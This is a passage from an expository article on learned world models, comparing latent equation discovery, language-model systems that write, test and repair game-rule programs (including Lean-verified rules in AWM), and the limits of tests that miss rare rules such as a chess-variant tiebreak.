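Here $\dot z$ is the rate of change of the latent state, $\theta(z)$ contains a constant, the latent variables and their products up to a chosen degree, and $\Xi$ is a table of coefficients. With three variables and products of at most two of them, each equation has 10 possible terms. A penalty on the coefficients pushes most of them towards zero, which leaves a short formula.

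They tested this version on 71 chaotic systems, which are sets of equations with no actions or rewards. For each system, they scrambled the true state into 50 numbers with a fixed random network and gave the learner only those numbers. The learned equations predicted the latent state about as well as a neural network did. The latent state matched the true state better when the systems had strong random disturbances. A linear map (plus a constant) from one to the other had a median $R^2$ of about 0.97 with these disturbances and about 0.7 without any.

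The paper prints the recovered equations for one system, SprottA, whose true equations are

$$\dot x = y \qquad \dot y = -x + yz \qquad \dot z = 1 - y^2$$

This example is favourable because Schmidt and colleagues chose it from the ten systems with the most accurate predictions, picking the one on which three training runs agreed best. Their measures for all 71 systems cover states and predictions, but not whether each equation has the right terms.

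Even correct equations can be hard to recognise, because the encoder learns its own coordinates. In suitable units, a weight on a spring obeys $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = -x$. If the encoder stores $p = x + v$ and $q = v$ instead, the same motion becomes $\dot p = 2q - p$ and $\dot q = q - p$. For SprottA, Schmidt and colleagues used the true states to convert the equations back to the usual coordinates, then dropped coefficients below 0.1. They also gave the learner the highest polynomial degree it would need. A scientist studying an unknown system would have neither the true states nor the degree.

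The study also includes three control tasks from camera images, in which $F$ was a neural network, so the agents produced no equations. After one second, their unrolled latent states were much closer to the encoded ones than TD-MPC2's were, with an average latent rollout consistency of 97.7% against 15.5%. They earned more reward than TD-MPC2 on Reacher (895 against 744), somewhat less on the pendulum (826 against 911) and far less on Cart Pole (232 against 894).

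Polynomials suit smooth physical motion better than board games. The capture rule in Go would be very awkward to write as a polynomial, but a short program can apply it by following a group from stone to stone.

### Propose, check and repair

Large language models can now write such programs. Most of these systems use some version of the following loop:

1. Record each transition, meaning the observation, the action and the next observation.
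2. Ask the language model for a program that predicts the next observation.
3. Run the program on every recorded transition and compare its predictions with what happened.
4. Send any mismatches back to the language model, which repairs the program.
5. Once the program fits the record, use it to plan. If a real move has an unexpected result, add that transition to the record and return to step 3.

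In noughts and crosses, the first program might put an X in whichever cell the player chooses. It would predict the first move correctly but fail on the second, which places an O. The repaired program would alternate between X and O.

This check is stricter than MuZero's loss because it compares complete observations. In the corridor with the lamp, a program whose lamp never changed colour would fail on the first recorded step, even though the lamp has no effect on the reward. But the check covers only what has already happened, so a noughts-and-crosses program that recognised rows and columns but not diagonals would pass until somebody won on a diagonal.

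In Google DeepMind's version, described in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model had the large advantage of being given each game's rules in English, along with five recorded games. It wrote Python functions for the legal moves, the transitions, the end of the game and the rewards, which cover all four kinds of rule. A tree search then used this code to plan. In all five games without hidden information, including a new variant of chess, this agent played about as well as the same search with the true code.

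The method worked less well on gin rummy, a card game with a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still failed more than a fifth of its tests on new transitions.

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a game's rules as a program without being given a description of them. The first program predicts that nothing ever changes. The surrounding software then blocks every move until the program reproduces all past transitions exactly. On ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games from the study of how many exposures a world model needs, Twin completed 179 of the 183 public levels, compared with 148 for the same language model without this loop.

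Skoutnev and colleagues found the goal harder to learn than the transitions. Every move provides evidence about transitions, but only a completed level confirms what counts as winning. Twin therefore guesses a goal, plans a route to it and tests the guess by going there. Its first guess was right on 156 of the levels it completed.

Twin assumes that the game is close to deterministic, so that a program can predict the next observation exactly. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, drop that assumption. Their system, OneLife, learns from a single episode of a survival game in which zombies move partly at random. A language model proposes many small laws, each with a condition for when it applies and a probability for each outcome. If several laws predict the same quantity, OneLife combines them:

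$$p(v) \;\propto\; \prod_i \phi_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

Here $\phi_i(v)$ is the probability that law $i$ gives to outcome $v$, and $\theta_i$ is the law's weight. Suppose one law gives a zombie an 80% chance of stepping towards the player and a 20% chance of stepping away. The predicted chance of stepping towards the player is 80% with a weight of 1, 67% with a weight of 0.5, and 50% with a weight of 0, as if the law did not exist. Training adjusts the weights to fit the recorded transitions, which pushes the weights of false laws towards zero.

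OneLife modelled the game better than a strong earlier method in 16 of 23 test scenarios. But it needs a list of the game's objects and their properties as input, so it can't learn from the screen alone.

### Ten rules per game

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating the rules compactly. Its three-stage system, AWM, played all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games using Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic.

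In the first stage, the language model explores the game and keeps a list of hypotheses. Each has an English description, a condition for when it applies, and a short Python function that checks it against a transition. If a hypothesis contradicts a recorded transition, the system blocks the next move until the language model revises or withdraws that hypothesis.

The second stage merges hypotheses that overlap. In the game lp85, buttons move coloured tiles, and the language model had written eleven hypotheses about four kinds of button. It replaced them with a single rule, that each button rearranges the tiles in its own fixed way. A merged rule could be so vague that it allows almost anything, so the system also tests it on deliberately corrupted transitions. The eleven hypotheses had rejected 55 of 120 corrupted transitions. The new rule rejected the same 55 and 21 more.

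The third stage translates the rules into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For example, rearranging tiles never changes the number of each colour, so if a level requires a yellow tile and the board has none, a Lean proof can show that no sequence of presses wins, including sequences nobody has tried.

Over the 25 games, the language model wrote 742 hypotheses and withdrew 143. The rest became 283 rules, from 6 to 21 per game, with a median of 10. Only 220 are in Lean. The other 63, including two rules in lp85 about how the remaining budget is displayed, are still in Python. The Lean models reproduced the winning runs of all 183 levels, but only for the parts of each game that they represent.

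Merging also helped the rules to generalise. In a game called ls20, walking into a wall uses up energy. The original hypotheses applied this energy loss only on the two levels where the agent had bumped into a wall, and they accepted 67–70% of valid transitions on new screens. The merged rule applied it everywhere, and the acceptance rate rose to at least 99.47%. Pan and colleagues ran this test on only three of the games.

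### Valid proofs from false rules

A proof in Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from the model's rules, but not that the game has those rules. Pan and colleagues tested this difference with two levels of a game in which every action uses up part of a budget. They set the budgets at 18 and 35, each one unit less than the minimum needed to win.

In all three runs on each level, AWM produced a valid proof that no win was possible within the budget under its learned rules. Four of the six runs also correctly identified the minimum budget needed to win, apart from differences in whether they counted the final move. The other two gave 20 instead of 19 and 47 instead of 36.

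Both errors came from false rules. One model omitted the rule that the player's block collects fuel when the block grows onto it. The other attributed a failed shot to its range, but the terrain had blocked it. With a budget of 19, the first model would have produced a false proof that a winnable level was impossible. After the researchers revealed only that a win was possible on a smaller budget, the system corrected both models within four more attempts.

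Explicit rules made errors like these easier to find. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues planted one false rule in a reference model and asked a language model to find a transition where the reference model and the game disagreed. The language model succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when given the reference model and a proof based on it, and in 29 when also given a list of the rules the proof relied on. Nobody can make such a list for a conclusion that MuZero reaches by unrolling its dynamics function.

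### A rule that random games seldom reach

A program can also get a perfect test score because no test case involves a rule it lacks. To show this, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, built a small chess variant on a 5 × 5 board with one extra rule. If neither side has captured the enemy general after 100 combined moves, the side with more pieces wins.

Random players usually lose a general long before the move limit, so the tiebreak decided only 76 of their 3,000 games (2.5%). Aguilar Martín estimates that it decides about half of the games between competent players. The true share may be lower, because in two other measurements only 43% and 27.5% of such games reached the move limit.

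The test required a program to predict every transition correctly in about 40 random games. If a rule decides a fraction $r$ of random games, the chance that $N$ games never involve it is

$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$, this is 36% for 40 games, 13% for 80 and 0.6% for 200.

To measure the harm, Aguilar Martín first wrote a program by hand that lacked the tiebreak and had a tree search plan with it. This search scored 0.404 against the same search using the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players used the true rules, the score was 0.495. The incomplete program was right about at least 98% of the positions that its search visited.

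The same thing happened with programs written by a language model. Aguilar Martín left the tiebreak out of the English rules and had the model write 20 programs. Nine passed the test, all in runs where no test game ended in a tiebreak win, and these nine scored only 0.345. When the rules included the tiebreak, all 20 programs passed and scored 0.471.

A larger test would have shown that the tiebreak rule was missing, but the language models did not work out the rule even from 54 real examples. When the description included the rule, they wrote it correctly at once. Aguilar Martín concludes that they translate rules into code and do not infer them. This conclusion is based on one rule and a few versions of GPT-5. Twin and AWM, which use newer language models that can choose their own experiments, clearly do infer rules from transitions.

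MuZero has the opposite weakness. Its training games would often include this tiebreak but seldom include moves that strong players avoid, which are common in random games. A good test of either kind of model would therefore use both random games and games by strong players. In another of Aguilar Martín's examples, replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player was enough to expose the error.

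### Interpreting afterwards or building structure in

Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to look for rules in a network whose training did not favor them. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, argue that interpretation after training explains "the *model*, not the *world*". If a network has learned a shortcut, a perfect analysis will find the shortcut. They cite the network that predicted planetary orbits without learning Newton's law, and networks trained on single-cell data, in which researchers found patterns that reflected which genes are active together, not which genes control others.

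They propose making the learner build its model out of mechanisms, each consisting of a few variables and a function describing how they change. Training would favour mechanisms that explain many observations. They concede that interpretation has had successes, such as finding features in protein models that correspond to known binding sites, but regard such successes as too unreliable to depend on.

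The opposing view, often called the Bitter Lesson, is that general methods with more data and computing power eventually beat methods that build in human ideas. Built-in structure helps only if it is the right structure, and somebody has to supply it. Schmidt and colleagues had to supply the degree of the equations, and Khan and colleagues had to supply the list of objects. MuZero learned Atari games from the screen without either. Where nobody knows the right variables, a flexible network may be the only model that works, and interpreting it afterwards may be the only way to learn from it.

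Language models weaken this objection because they already have a large vocabulary. Twin and AWM receive games as grids of coloured cells, and the language model identifies the objects. But people designed those games for other people to work out, so human concepts fit them well. The results are therefore weaker evidence about environments that nobody designed.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Someone who wants to know the rules of an unfamiliar game should probably have a language model write a program and test it. That program would not explain why a particular MuZero agent misjudges a ko, because it is a separate model and could be right where the agent's model is wrong. Explaining the agent's mistake requires explaining its model rather than the world.

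None of these studies combined the two approaches, but it could be done. A researcher could unroll a frozen MuZero network from many positions, decode the results and ask a language model to write a program that reproduces them, including any errors. The program would then describe the rules the network had learned, although it could not be more reliable than the decoder.

### Costs, environments and playing strength

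The systems differ in what they know at the start, how much experience they need and where they work:

| System | Given in advance | Experience | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | List of actions, legal moves at the root | A million training steps of 2,048 positions (board games) | Board games, Atari screens |
| world2vec with equations | Highest degree of the equations | 1,000 simulated runs per system | Smooth systems without actions |
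| Lehrach and colleagues | Rules in English | 5 recorded games | Two-player board and card games |
| OneLife | Objects and their properties | One episode | Survival game with chance events |
| Twin | Nothing about the particular game | Tens of transitions | Nearly deterministic grid puzzles |
| AWM | Nothing about the particular game | 24,604 moves over 25 games | Deterministic grid puzzles |

The code-writing systems need far less experience of the game than MuZero, but they depend on a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and code. For simple games with known rules, the cost beyond that training is tiny. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language models for the entire study. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the code is right, a tree search can use it with no further training.

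Discovering unknown rules takes more time and money. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, had language-model agents play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The median game took nearly four and a half hours, and the longest took more than 53. The whole study used nine language-model subscriptions, which cost $1,800 in total.

No study has tested these systems against MuZero. Lehrach and colleagues' agents played about as well as a search that used the true rules, but that search had no trained policy or value network, so the result shows that the code was accurate, not that the play was strong. The rules of Go fit into a short program, but a search that has only the rules cannot judge a mid-game position well. A correct program could replace the simulator that AlphaZero trains with, but AlphaZero would still need long training.

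On ARC-AGI-3, AWM scored 99.9 out of 100 and won using 43% as many moves as the human baseline. That count excludes earlier practice sessions, which AWM had in 22 of the 25 games. Including practice and failed attempts, it made 24,604 moves, more than the baseline's 17,135. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 using tools for running code, but not AWM's procedure.

Rodionov tested whether an explicit model improves play. One version of the agent kept only written notes about the game, though it could still run short pieces of code. A second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. With GPT-5.5, the notes-only version scored higher than the second at both levels of reasoning effort (58.9 to 51.2 and 72.5 to 69.7). A third version, which also had to simplify its program and check it against every recorded transition, scored highest in all four main comparisons, with 65.6 and 74.8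 on GPT-5.5, but used substantially more computing. Each version played each game only once per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the notes-only version completed every level with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.
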